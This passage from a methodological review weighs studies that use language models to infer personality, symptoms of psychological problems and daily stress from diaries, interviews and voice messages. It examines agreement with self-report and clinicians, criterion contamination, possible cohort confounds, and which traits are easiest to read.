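The models answered personality questions as each speaker would, rather than as outside observers, according to *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan news release about the study. For mental health, Ringwald and colleagues similarly told the model to "respond as if you are the participant" and to use the context to work out how strongly the person had probably felt or shown each quality.

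Wright and colleagues describe the models' agreement with self-report as comparable to or better than that of ratings by other people, questionnaires answered repeatedly during daily life, and models trained specifically to predict personality. In the averages from Connelly and Ones, a friend's ratings correlate .29 to .40 with self-report, and a family member's correlate .37 to .48. The mental-health scores from the same diaries were also in that range, with an average correlation of .42 with self-report across five kinds of problem. In a group of 108, a correlation of .42 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about .25 to .56, so it is still very uncertain whether the models do better than a friend.

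The study did not ask participants' friends or relatives to rate them, so it did not test the suggestion at the start of the news release that AI may understand a person better than close family and friends do. Instead, it used published figures for other people as the comparison. A published average is a reasonable benchmark, but these participants may have been unusually easy or hard to judge, and only ratings by people who knew them could show that.

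The models also had an advantage over friends because they worked from diaries, which, like the questionnaires, are the speakers' own accounts of how they behaved and felt. Someone who thinks of himself as patient will probably describe himself as the patient one in a family argument, and will also tick "patient" on the form. A friend who saw the argument might disagree with both. Higher agreement with self-report therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate picture of the person.

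The models' scores were also related to people's emotions, stress and social behaviour in daily life, and to whether they had received a psychiatric diagnosis or sought treatment. This is useful evidence, because scores that only imitated questionnaire answers might not be related to anything else. But the video diaries covered the same days as the reports of emotion and stress. People who had a miserable week would describe it in both, which would produce a correlation even if the scores reflected nothing lasting about their personality. The researchers had also recruited the diary group so that people with and without a history of treatment were equally represented. Such a sample probably varies more in neuroticism than the general population, which makes a correlation with treatment easier to find.

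The study did not test whether accuracy differed by age, gender or race, and its samples were too small to give a useful answer. The diary group, for example, had 57 women and 51 men, so even a gap between a correlation of .50 for women and .30 for men could easily be due to chance.

### Averaging over models

The seven models differed in how well they agreed with self-report, and the average of their scores agreed best. The likely gain from averaging depends on how similar the models' scores are. If each of k models correlates r with self-report, and any two models correlate q with each other, the average correlates

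r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × q)).

The Kent State University group behind the interview study measured agreement between models on a sample of real transcripts. For GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller version of DeepSeek R1, the intraclass correlation between models was .54 to .76, depending on the trait. If the correlation between models, q, is .65 and each model correlates .30 with self-report, the average of two models would correlate .33 with self-report and the average of seven .36. An unlimited number of similar models would reach .37, so adding a second model gives nearly half of the possible gain.

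Averaging also removes the need to choose a model. Without self-reports, a researcher cannot tell which of seven models works best on a new kind of text, so averaging is safer than guessing. However, it does not correct errors that all the models share.

### Five hundred interviews

The Kent State interviews came from five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress. The researchers had interviewed 254 adults after an injury or traumatic event, 103 active-duty firefighters, 84 first-year college students, 61 people with multiple sclerosis and 53 other adults from the community. Of these 555 people, 518 had completed the BFI-10, a questionnaire with two items for each Big Five trait.

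Interviewers asked each person three to five questions and let them speak for up to three minutes on each. They began with a neutral question about what the person had done the day before. In most cases they then asked about a difficulty the researchers had chosen in advance, such as firefighting or living with an illness, and how the person coped with it. They also asked about a bad event and a good one. Transcripts averaged 2,955 words, considerably more than a person's combined diaries.

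The group published its first results in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), which tested GPT-4.1 mini, Llama and DeepSeek. The models filled in the ten items on each speaker's behalf, and their answers correlated with the speaker's own at between −.18 and .27. GPT-4.1 mini did best on "tends to be lazy". The paper suggests that people talk openly about procrastinating or avoiding work, while a quality like being reserved shows mainly in what a person leaves out.

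*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added GPT-5 mini to the comparison. For all four models, no whole-trait rating correlated above .25 with people's questionnaire scores. The October 2026 paper repeated the test with GPT-5 mini and a slightly revised prompt. It also fine-tuned several models, which means training them further on labelled examples, in this case transcripts paired with the speakers' questionnaire scores.

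Zhu and colleagues got the strongest result by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on 80 per cent of the interviews and testing it on the other 20 per cent, about 104 people. They trained it twice with the same settings.

| Trait | Self-report mean (SD) | GPT-4.1 mini, zero-shot | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 2.74 (1.30) | .25 | .16 | .69, .72 |
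| Agreeableness | 2.63 (1.13) | .13 | .07 | .63, .63 |
| Neuroticism | 2.93 (1.23) | .07 | −.03 | .42, .40 |
| Extraversion | 3.03 (1.09) | .04 | −.09 | .39, .17 |
| Openness | 3.35 (0.63) | .02 | −.03 | −.09, −.14 |

The zero-shot column for GPT-4.1 mini comes from the 2025 papers, and the GPT-5 mini column comes from October 2026. For the same base model, training raised the correlation on conscientiousness from .25 to about .70 but did not improve the correlation on openness.

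The zero-shot scores were consistent between runs, so random variation does not explain their weak agreement with the questionnaires. When the group scored 50 of the transcripts three times, the intraclass correlation was at least .81 for every trait. The models also agreed fairly well with one another, most of all on neuroticism (.76), although none of them correlated above .07 with self-reported neuroticism. Their scores evidently reflected something real in the transcripts, but it had little to do with how people had described themselves on the questionnaire.

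*Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) prints GPT-5 mini's full reasoning about one student's interview. She had described a hectic week of trying to join a sorority, with long events, new acquaintances and delight at being accepted. GPT-5 mini rated her extraversion at 4.5, citing the constant socialising and her talkative style, but she had rated herself at 2.0. Most human readers would probably have made the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues attribute errors like this to confusing temporary states with lasting traits, and here the model seems to have taken an unusual week for a typical one.

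### Testing the explanations

The BFI-10 is an obvious possible explanation because two items can't measure a trait very precisely. In the October 2026 paper, Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how well a scale's items agree with each other, was .43 for openness and .69 for conscientiousness. The attenuation formula gives a rough estimate of how much low reliability reduces correlations. If a model's scores correlate .40 with a long questionnaire whose reliability is .85, the expected correlation is .36 with a scale whose reliability is .69 and .28 with one whose reliability is .43, neither of which is close to zero. Alpha also tends to understate the reliability of short scales whose items deliberately cover different sides of a trait, so the actual reduction would be even smaller.

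The way the researchers prepared the transcripts could have affected the 2025 results. They converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and stopwords, which are common words that many language programs discard. The standard English list they used includes "I", "no" and "not", so "I was not nervous" would become "nervous". It isn't clear that every model received the text in this form, since GPT-5 mini's comments on the student mention her "umm"s and repetitions. But the October 2026 paper kept the transcripts in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions included, and GPT-5 mini did no better. Its correlation for conscientiousness was .20 in 2025 and .16 in 2026.

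Averaging the models' scores would not have fixed the poor interview results either. The three models for which the group measured agreement had zero-shot correlations of .04, −.05 and −.10 for extraversion, so the average of their scores would also correlate at about zero. For conscientiousness, the formula predicts about .23 for the average of the three, slightly below what GPT-4.1 mini achieved alone. The choice of models could matter more than their number. Ringwald and colleagues used full-sized models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 for their mental-health scores, whereas the two OpenAI models in the interview studies were "mini" versions. Nobody has published results from the larger models on the Kent State interviews, so this explanation is untested.

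The prompts are harder to rule out as a cause of the low agreement. For whole traits, the Kent State group asked for all five scores in one reply, and for single items they told the model to act as a clinical psychologist. They did not ask it to answer as the speaker. This might matter because self-report records how people see themselves, and a psychologist's view of a sorority recruit could reasonably differ from her own. The item prompt also defined 3 as "neutral or unclear", so a 3 could mean that the speaker was average or that the transcript held no evidence. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference, with GPT-5 mini's correlation for conscientiousness going from .158 to .155.

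Repeated recordings probably explain more, because fifteen diaries sample fifteen days and an interview samples only one. Ringwald and colleagues compared the models' mental-health scores from two halves of the diaries and report a split-half reliability of .70. If that figure is for the average of 15 diaries, applying the formula for averaging raters in reverse gives a reliability of only about .13 for a single diary. A correlation of .40 for the whole set would then fall to about .18 for one day. An interview is 25 times as long as a diary and covers several subjects, so its correlation should be higher, but a single interview can't show whether the speaker's week was typical.

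This can't be the full explanation, because Wright and colleagues also found good agreement in the stream-of-thought group, which made longer recordings instead of daily ones. That result suggests that the subject matter may also play a part. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people reveal more when they talk freely than when they answer set questions. The choice of topic is itself informative, since one person's most significant event of the day may be an argument with a colleague and another's a good run in the park. A firefighter who has to describe a frightening incident doesn't make that choice, and the severity of the fire is weak evidence of how much the firefighter usually worries. If the models rated the event more than the person, they could easily agree with each other on neuroticism while disagreeing with the self-reports.

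The diaries were still partly guided by a prompt that asked people directly how they had behaved and felt, which may be close to an ideal question for guessing questionnaire answers. Scoring a few sets of diaries and interviews from the same people, with the same models and scoring prompt, would separate these explanations far better than comparing the existing studies.

### What the fine-tuned model learned

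The fine-tuned results appear to show that the interviews contained plenty of information about personality that the zero-shot models failed to use. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports a similar advantage for customised models, which lends this some support. But the gain in the Kent State data is so large that it needs a closer look.

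A correlation of .72 with a scale whose reliability is .69 implies a correlation of about .86 with the underlying trait, or higher if the model's own scores contain error. By comparison, a family member's ratings of conscientiousness correlate .42 with self-report. It would be surprising if a few minutes of talk about firefighting or an injury revealed so much more than years of living together.

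The model might have learned to recognize which of the five cohorts each speaker came from. This would have been easy, because the firefighters talked about fires and the patients about their illness. If one cohort scored higher on conscientiousness than another, a model could predict the cohort's average for each speaker and achieve a good correlation without distinguishing between any two firefighters.

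A model that recognised only a person's cohort would achieve a correlation equal to the square root of the share of variance that lies between cohorts. To reach .71, half of the variance in conscientiousness would have to lie between cohorts. That is a large share, but the self-reports are unusual enough to make it conceivable. Their mean for conscientiousness was 2.74 and their standard deviation 1.30, compared with 3.55 and .73 in the human comparison sample in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*. Scores from a two-item scale should vary somewhat more than scores from the 44-item questionnaire used there, because they contain more random error, but this alone would raise the standard deviation only to about .8.

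The BFI-10 has nine possible scores for each trait, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. If equal numbers of people had each score, the standard deviation would be 1.29. Personality scores normally cluster around an average, but the standard deviation for conscientiousness in the interview sample was slightly higher than 1.29. A mixture of a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group would produce such a spread. If the groups were equal in size and the difference between them accounted for half the variance, one would average about 3.7 and the other about 1.8.

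An average of 1.8 would be very unusual for any ordinary group of adults. If the cohorts really differed that much, a more likely explanation than personality would be that the five original studies did not all code the questionnaire in the same direction. When pooling data from several studies, it is easy to forget to reverse an item such as "tends to be lazy".

One result for single items fits this suspicion. GPT-5 mini's answers to "tends to be lazy" were off by 2.55 points on average, whereas a program that answered 3 every time could never be off by more than 2. For many speakers, the model's answer and the recorded one must have been near opposite ends of the scale. Inconsistent coding could cause this, but so could very inaccurate ratings of laziness. Inconsistent coding would also help explain the weak zero-shot results, because accurate ratings would correlate positively with the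 recorded scores in one cohort and negatively in another.

The researchers also used a simple regression to predict the traits from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. When they trained the regression on only 82 interviews, the correlations averaged .31 across the five traits. With 414 interviews, the average was .27. A subtle signal would normally take more than 82 examples to learn, so the regression may have relied on something easier to detect, such as whether the person was a firefighter. But the researchers had not tuned the regression's settings, and they point out that this could also explain why more data didn't help.

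The correlation for conscientiousness also varied with the embedding model, from .17 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and .39 with E5-large-v2 to .48 and .57 with two OpenAI models. The first two can process only the first few hundred words of a transcript, where everyone describes the previous day. The OpenAI models can process enough text to include the questions that differed between cohorts. This pattern would be expected if the predictions relied mainly on differences between cohorts, but longer text also provides more evidence about personality.

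Other results count against the cohort explanation. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, processed each transcript in chunks and should have been able to distinguish students from firefighters easily. Yet after fine-tuning, its correlations for conscientiousness were only .14 to .35. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same interviews, reports a correlation of .07 for conscientiousness with the smaller of the two OpenAI embeddings. The October 2026 paper reports .48 with the same embedding and type of regression. With about 104 people in the test set, an unlucky split of the data is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The two analyses probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how the researchers prepared the text or the scores.

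Coding differences can't explain all of the weak zero-shot results either. The group's study of single items found equally weak correlations in 102 people, nearly all men, who look very much like the firefighter cohort alone. They presumably all filled in the same form, with the same coding.

Three checks on the existing data would settle most of this. The researchers could calculate the correlation separately within each cohort, where knowing the cohort is no help. They could train the model on four cohorts and test it on the fifth. They could also predict everyone's score from the cohort label alone and see how close the correlation comes to .72. Until then, the fine-tuned results are weak evidence about how much information about personality the interviews contain. The two training runs add little reassurance because both used the same test set, so they can't show whether those 104 people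 were typical.

### Which traits are easiest to read

The trait on which models agree best with people's own questionnaires varies between studies. In the Kent State interviews, agreement was highest for conscientiousness with every zero-shot model except DeepSeek, for which agreeableness was slightly higher, and extraversion was among the worst traits. When Piastra and Catellani scored student essays with GPT-4o, neuroticism had the highest correlation. Di Cursi and colleagues found openness and agreeableness relatively easy to detect and extraversion and neuroticism hard. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot asked people questions aimed at each trait, and agreement was highest for extraversion (.58) and lowest for agreeableness (.38).

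Some of this variation is noise. Matšenas and colleagues had 33 participants, so the confidence interval runs from about .30 to .77 for extraversion and from .04 to .64 for agreeableness. The order of these two traits could easily reverse in a second sample. Even in larger studies, the correlations can be too close together for the order of the traits to mean much. On Facebook updates, Peters and Matz found an average correlation of .29, with all five traits between .22 and .33.

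The order of the traits depends partly on the text, because a trait can show only where the situation allows it. People describing how they handled their job or treatment will mention whether they followed a plan, which is evidence of conscientiousness. They have less reason to mention art or ideas. In GPT-5 mini's assessment, for example, the sorority recruit's account was more social and practical than intellectual. Strangers usually judge extraversion best, but much of what they notice is volume, speed and ease with other people, which a transcript leaves out. Interviews also require everyone to talk, so a quiet person who answers five questions at length produces about as much text as a sociable one.

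Correlations also shrink when the people in a sample differ little on a trait. The standard deviation for openness in the interviews was .63, about half that for conscientiousness. If a model achieves a correlation of .30 in a group whose standard deviation is 1, and judges people just as accurately in a group whose standard deviation is .63, the correlation falls to about .19. The low reliability of the two openness items would reduce it further. Openness may therefore have shown a weak correlation in the interviews even if it was no harder to detect than the other traits. In a sample that researchers have balanced for psychiatric treatment, people differ unusually widely in neuroticism, which makes that trait look easier to rate.

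Finally, studies measure success in different ways, and the choice can affect which traits look easiest to rate. Di Cursi and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers, which can make a trait look easy when the model favours the more common label. In the interview studies, openness had the smallest average error of the five traits for every zero-shot model. For GPT-4.1 mini, that error was .54 points, but the correlation for openness was .02, the lowest of the five traits.

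Researchers can therefore choose a trait to score by considering whether the text gives people a reason to show it, and whether the people in the sample differ enough on it for a model to tell them apart. A general ranking of traits is little help with this choice.

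## Agreement with symptoms, clinical interviews and daily stress

Researchers can test a model's ratings of symptoms and stress in ways that they cannot test its ratings of personality traits. They can compare symptom ratings with clinical interviews instead of relying only on questionnaires, and they can check whether stress ratings follow a person's changes in stress from day to day. Ringwald and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the 108 adults whose one-minute video diaries were discussed in the previous section.

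### Five kinds of problem in a one-minute diary

Six models (Grok 3, GPT-5, Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated every transcript from 0 to 100 on five broad domains of psychological problems. Negative affectivity covers worry, sadness and other distress, and detachment covers withdrawal from people and from pleasure. Disinhibition covers impulsive behaviour, and antagonism covers hostility, deceit and self-importance. Anankastia is excessive self-control, as in rigid perfectionism.

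The researchers used a prompt template with blanks for the domain's name and a list of its signs. The models were instructed to answer as the participant and judge from context, which takes more than spotting symptom words. For example, a man who says he still goes to football every week but no longer gets anything out of it has described a loss of pleasure without naming it. The researchers averaged the six models' scores.

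At the end of each day, participants also answered 81 questions about the past 24 hours, such as whether they had acted aggressively toward someone. People's average model scores correlated .42 with their average self-reports (.32 to .61 across the five domains). Daily departures from a person's own average correlated .28 (.20 to .43). Negative affectivity had the highest correlation in both comparisons.

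Ringwald and colleagues point out that .42 is close to the agreement between people's own reports of their psychological problems and reports by others who know them (.43 to .45). The comparison slightly favours the models, because the statistical method behind the .42 estimates each person's long-run average and allows for the limited number of diaries, whereas published figures for friends and relatives usually come from raw questionnaire scores. If the split-half reliability of .70 applies to the average of all a person's diaries, the raw averages would correlate only about .35 with self-report.

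### Separating people and tracking change

A model can rank people correctly and still be wrong every time about how each person changes over time. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate their stress from 0 to 10 on three days, and a model scores their diaries on the same scale.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Model's score for Ana | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
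| Ben's own rating | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Model's score for Ben | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The model gets both averages exactly right, but its scores fall as each person's stress rises. A researcher who pooled the six days would find a correlation of .81 and might conclude that the model tracks stress well.

This could happen if Ben complains more than Ana every day of the week, and both say less when they are busiest. A long illness, a bad job or a gloomy way of talking can distinguish one person from another without changing from day to day. Scores may also follow each person's good and bad days but fail to show clearly who is worse off overall, because people differ in how freely they talk about their feelings.

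The within-person correlation matters most to a clinician watching for a relapse. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert correlations into rates of correct guesses, a correlation of .28 means the model correctly classifies a day as better or worse than usual for that person about 59 per cent of the time. For negative affectivity, at .43, the rate is 64 per cent. Some of the error probably comes from the diaries. A daily score is based on a short account of one event, and someone may describe a pleasant lunch from an otherwise miserable day. Such mismatches tend to average out over two weeks, but not within a single day.

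### Telling one problem from another

A detachment score is of little use if it rises with every kind of distress. To test for this, Ringwald and colleagues correlated each model-scored domain with all five self-reported domains. Each domain correlated most strongly with its self-reported counterpart, both between people and within the same person over time.

The models' ratings agreed less with a questionnaire on the same five domains that participants had completed before the diaries began. The average correlation between matching domains fell to .28, and in several cases the strongest correlation was with a different domain. Participants' own daily reports also matched this questionnaire poorly domain by domain, so the models' errors can't fully explain the weaker agreement.

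For each domain, the researchers correlated the models' scores with 48 other measures, such as attachment style, narcissism and interpersonal problems. They did the same with self-reports, then correlated the two lists of correlations. The lists were least alike for antagonism and anankastia. A day-to-day version of this analysis used seven measures, mainly of mood, stress and impulsiveness. Its two lists correlated .95 on average.

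That figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The two lists could correlate perfectly even if every correlation for the models were half as large as the one for self-report. With only seven measures, almost any sign of a bad day would also produce a similar list, with positive correlations for stress and negative ones for good mood.

Closely related conditions are even harder to separate. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, used 11 open models of at most 21 billion parameters to score depression from 189 interviews. Lin combined the models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 versions of the rating. Only 4 per cent of them correlated significantly more strongly with a depression questionnaire than with one for post-traumatic stress. But the two questionnaires correlated .84 with each other, so these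 interviews can hardly show whether the models detected depression or general distress.

### Agreement with clinicians

Doctoral trainees in clinical psychology interviewed Ringwald's participants before the diaries began. The interviews are a demanding reference because they used different questions and took place on different days from the text that the models scored. The models' and interviewers' ratings of negative affectivity correlated at .54. The correlations were .32 for disinhibition and .28 for detachment, but below .15 for antagonism and anankastia. With 108 people, a correlation of .28 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about .10 to .45, so chance may account for part of the gap between detachment and the two weakest domains.

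Other correlations suggest that several of the scores reflect a good deal of general distress. The disinhibition score correlated .50 with the interviewers' ratings of negative affectivity, more than with their ratings of disinhibition, and only .18 with harmful alcohol and drug use. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to justify its scores, it cited drinking alone when feeling low as evidence of negative affectivity, because it was a way to avoid bad feelings. This would fit the weak correlation with substance use, although a justification written afterwards may not match how the model arrived at the score. Similarly, the antagonism score correlated .36 with interview-rated negative affectivity. People who describe a quarrel are often upset about it, and the score may reflect their distress more than their hostility.

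Ringwald and colleagues attribute the poor result for antagonism to what people choose to disclose. Self-reported antagonism was more strongly associated with narcissism and impulsiveness than the models' scores were. Someone may admit to manipulating a colleague when a questionnaire asks, but is unlikely to describe it on video as the event of their day.

The researchers explain anankastia differently. The models' scores reflected emotional restraint, avoidance of risk and rigid morality, which are central to the concept, more clearly than self-reports did. The researchers therefore suggest that the models may have captured anankastia better than the participants' own answers. The interviews only weakly support this, because the models' scores correlated .30 with symptoms of depression and anxiety but not with the interviewers' ratings of anankastia. Daily self-reports of antagonism and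 anankastia also did not match the interviews, with correlations below .12. Either both daily methods miss these problems, or the interviews measured them poorly.

### Interviews that contain the answers

Models agree much more closely with a clinical interview when they read the transcript of that same interview. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. They recruited 110 people at a university and gave each two interviews. One resembled a first appointment with a therapist and covered education, relationships, health and coping. The other asked ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, and the number of symptoms present was the reference score. Participants also completed the PHQ-9 questionnaire.

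| Model | Diagnostic interview, against its own symptom count | Life-history interview, against the same count | Diagnostic interview, against PHQ-9 | Life-history interview, against PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | .90 | .57 | .53 | .55 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .56 | .54 | .49 |
| Llama 3 70B | .88 | .63 | .50 | .51 |

The correlations near .90 come from criterion contamination, which means the prediction and the reference use the same information. When an interviewer asks about trouble sleeping and the person answers "yes", the model only has to record the answer. These correlations show that a model could replace a second human scorer, but not that it can recognise depression in other conversations.

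The advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues compared both sets of scores with the PHQ-9. GPT-4 Turbo's scores from the life histories correlated .55 with the PHQ-9, almost as high as the .58 for symptom counts from trained interviewers who asked about symptoms directly. The life-history interview overlapped somewhat with the symptom questions, since it asked about sleep, appetite and mental health, but leaving out the sleep or appetite symptom changed the correlations by about .04 at most.

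In the video diaries, people were asked how they had felt, which partly overlaps with the questionnaire they filled in the same day. This overlap may have raised the .42 for self-report, but it can't explain the .54 for negative affectivity in clinical interviews that took place before the diaries.

### Stated and unstated symptoms

A model can estimate the total severity of depression reasonably well while getting many individual symptoms wrong, because missed symptoms and false alarms partly cancel out in the total. From the life histories, GPT-4 Turbo found only 40 per cent of the symptoms identified in the diagnostic interview. Of the symptoms it marked as present, 37 per cent were correct.

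The model could not have avoided some of these errors. One student described eating healthily and not being picky, so the model correctly found no sign of an appetite problem, but the student reported a change in appetite in the diagnostic interview a little later. Other errors came from misreading. The model sometimes took past distress for a current symptom, or counted a remark about a family history of mental illness as evidence of depression.

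A language model can detect a symptom that someone states, such as waking at four every morning, or infer one that they don't mention. If a woman says only that she feels hopeless, a model can guess that she sleeps badly, because many people with depression do. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of stated and unstated symptoms. Correlations with self-report were .18 higher on average when people had mentioned the symptom explicitly, but they did so in only about a quarter of cases. GPT-4 estimated unmentioned low mood largely from a stated loss of interest or pleasure, and unmentioned sleep problems mainly from low mood.

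Inferred symptoms add little independent evidence. If a model gives someone a high score for poor sleep only because the person is hopeless, the score describes the typical patient and will be wrong for a hopeless person who sleeps ten hours a night. Such scores can improve an estimate of overall severity, but they are a poor basis for research on which symptoms occur together, because the model infers some symptoms from others.

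Instructions for handling unmentioned symptoms can change who appears to be depressed. In one condition, Lin told the models to rate only symptoms that the person explicitly reported and to treat all others as absent. Compared with the other instructions, this lowered the median share of people above the usual screening cut-off by 27 percentage points. This approach will miss people who don't mention their symptoms, but letting models infer unreported symptoms will flag some people who have none.

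Interviewers can reduce the problem by asking more specific questions. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores in Patients At-Risk for Schizophrenia*, a model scored interviews with people at high risk of psychosis and agreed with clinical ratings about as closely as human raters agreed with each other. It usually did better on semi-structured interviews than on open conversations, in which people did not always mention symptoms such as guilt or anxiety. Some of this advantage again comes from contamination, because the semi-structured interview asked about many of the same symptoms as the rating scale.

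When researchers can't ask more questions, they can have the model report how strong its evidence is. Li and colleagues did this and changed weakly supported "yes" answers to "no". For the life histories, the correlation with the symptom count rose from .57 to .64 for GPT-4 Turbo and from .56 to .62 for GPT-4o.

### Covering the ways people express a problem

A method can also miss a problem that someone states plainly, if it doesn't recognise the words. Content validity is how fully a measure covers a construct. A questionnaire needs to ask about all the main symptoms, while Low and colleagues take content validity for a text measure to mean recognising the range of ways people express the construct. A detector of eating problems that responds to "bulimia" but not to "anorexia" has poor content validity, even if "anorexia" is so rare in the test data that the omission barely affects its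 accuracy.

To test this, they used lists of words and phrases that clinicians had unanimously judged typical of a problem, such as "I'm a burden" for feeling like a burden to others, and counted how many each method recognised. They also tested how well the methods identified 13 issues, including suicidal thoughts, bullying and eating problems, in conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American text-message counselling service. The volunteer counsellor had recorded the issue after each conversation.

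Two of the methods used word lists. One list was LIWC, and the other was the Suicide Risk Lexicon, which the researchers had built for this subject. Both methods had to be trained on labelled conversations to set the weight of each category. Another method used embeddings to find the passage in a conversation closest in meaning to a typical phrase. The last used Gemma, a family of small open language models, with no training examples.

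In the results below, AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen conversation about the issue than to a randomly chosen conversation about something else. Guessing gives an AUC of .50.

| Method | Labelled conversations for training | Average AUC | Typical phrases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 4,000 | .82 | 77% |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 4,000 | .86 | 99% |
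| Embeddings, one typical phrase | 0 | .82 | 51% |
| Embeddings, many typical phrases | 0 | .82 | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | 0 | .61 | 92% |
| Gemma 7B | 0 | .82 | 91% |

Measured by AUC, the embedding method with a single phrase identified the issues as well as Gemma 7B did, but it recognised only half of the typical phrases. Gemma 7B recognised 91 per cent of them on average, though only 50 per cent for its worst issue.

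The phrases in the phrase test came from the Suicide Risk Lexicon, so that lexicon and the embedding method that used its phrases were almost certain to do well. The test also counts only hits, so a program that answered "yes" to everything would score 100 per cent. This may help explain why Gemma 2B recognised 92 per cent of the phrases but told real conversations apart only slightly better than chance.

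For privacy reasons, Low and colleagues ran only Gemma on the crisis conversations, on their own computers, so these results do not show how well leading language models would handle such conversations. They sent public Reddit posts to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, and asked them to identify the forum each post came from. Both models reached an AUC of .91 with no training, compared with .93 for the Suicide Risk Lexicon and .90 for LIWC after 4,000 training posts. They also recognised more than 90 per cent of the typical phrases. Their main advantage over a good word list was that they needed no labelled data.

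### Daily stress among call-centre workers

Language models had a larger advantage over word counts in a study of everyday stress. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, followed 279 Korean call-centre workers for 15 days and collected 3,556 days of usable data. Workers recorded three voice messages a day and rated their stress from 0 to 10 at midday and in the evening. GPT-5.2 read each day's transcripts, which totalled about 98 words, and scored them from 0 to 1 on 13 qualities, including negative emotion, anxiety, time pressure, bodily complaints and coping.

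GPT-5.2's scores were highly repeatable. When it scored 200 entries five times each, the ICC averaged .942 for a single run and .987 for the mean of five runs. The single-run figure applies to the study's main scores, because the study scored each day once. People's average scores from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at .94.

GPT-5.2's agreement with LIWC varied with the quality being rated. The correlation was .79 for references to other people and .72 for talk about work, which both involve recognisable words, but .38 for negative emotion and only .08 for anxiety. Jeong and colleagues suggest that Korean speakers often hedge anxiety or imply it by describing the situation. LIWC also scored machine translations, because no maintained Korean version exists. A low correlation can't show which method is wrong, but GPT-5.2's anxiety scores did rise on days when workers reported more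 stress.

The researchers then tested how much each set of scores helped predict daily stress. The baseline was a regression on age, sex, depressive symptoms, personality, word count and a few other facts about the worker. They tested every regression on workers whose data had not been used to fit it.

| Information in the regression | Variance in daily stress explained | Average error (0–10 scale) |
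|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.2% | 1.63 |
| Baseline and LIWC | 16.9% | 1.58 |
| Baseline and GPT-5.2 | 30.4% | 1.41 |
| All three | 31.3% | 1.39 |

GPT-5.2's scores more than doubled the explained variance, although the average error fell by only about a fifth of a point. GPT-5.2 produced the 13 scores zero-shot, but the regression learned how to combine them from thousands of stress ratings, so the 30.4 per cent does not measure how well GPT-5.2 would rate stress directly.

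The workers' instructions also made their stress easier to predict. At midday and in the evening, the app prompted them to describe the stress of the past few hours, and they rated that stress immediately afterwards. Someone who has just described angry callers and a missed lunch will probably choose a rating that matches that description. This resembles the contamination in Li's diagnostic interviews, and ordinary conversation would probably predict stress less well. The comparison with LIWC is more trustworthy because both methods scored the same recordings, though translation put LIWC at some disadvantage.

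The scores did follow changes in stress within people. On days when a worker's negative emotion was one standard deviation above that worker's usual level, stress was .68 points higher. Other qualities seemed to relate to stress differently within and between people. Workers reported more stress on days when they mentioned others more than usual (.23 points), but those who generally mentioned others more were not clearly more stressed (.09 points, with a confidence interval that included zero). The confidence intervals for the two effects overlap, so this difference is tentative. Measuring how far someone is from their usual level also requires recordings from other days, so a monitoring service could not do it on a person's first day.

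Three experts, a psychiatrist and two clinical psychologists, compared GPT-5.2's and LIWC's scores for 104 transcripts without being told which method had produced which scores. They preferred GPT-5.2's scores in 83.7 per cent of their 312 decisions and LIWC's in 13.1 per cent. Jeong and colleagues had chosen the transcripts on which the methods disagreed most, so the preference rate could be quite different on ordinary days. The experts' preference for one set of scores also doesn't show that those scores were accurate. The experts' initials match those of three of the paper's authors, who may have been able to guess which scores came from which method.

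### When the reference is wrong

A disagreement between a model and a questionnaire counts as the model's error, even if the questionnaire is inaccurate. Jeong and colleagues used the Perceived Stress Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that workers completed after the 15 days. They counted a score of 19 or more as high stress, although the scale has no agreed clinical cut-off. A worker who scores 18 may be no less stressed than one who scores 19, but a model that flags both is counted as wrong only about the first.

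A regression using the baseline information and GPT-5.2's scores misclassified 42 workers. The same three experts read these workers' transcripts and daily ratings and chose likely causes for each error. For the 17 workers whom the regression had wrongly flagged, 53 per cent of the causes they chose were problems with the questionnaire label. For the 25 whom it had missed, 50 per cent were problems with the model. The experts noted that the model had failed to recognise people who spoke positively as a defence and people who expressed distress only vaguely.

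This is reasonable evidence that some apparent false alarms were real stress, but it can't show how accurate the model was, because the experts reviewed only the cases where the prediction disagreed with the label. If the label and the prediction agreed but were both wrong, the case would have counted as correct and not been reviewed. Reviewing only disagreements can therefore raise a model's measured accuracy but never lower it. The experts also knew both the label and the prediction, which could have influenced which one they judged to be wrong.

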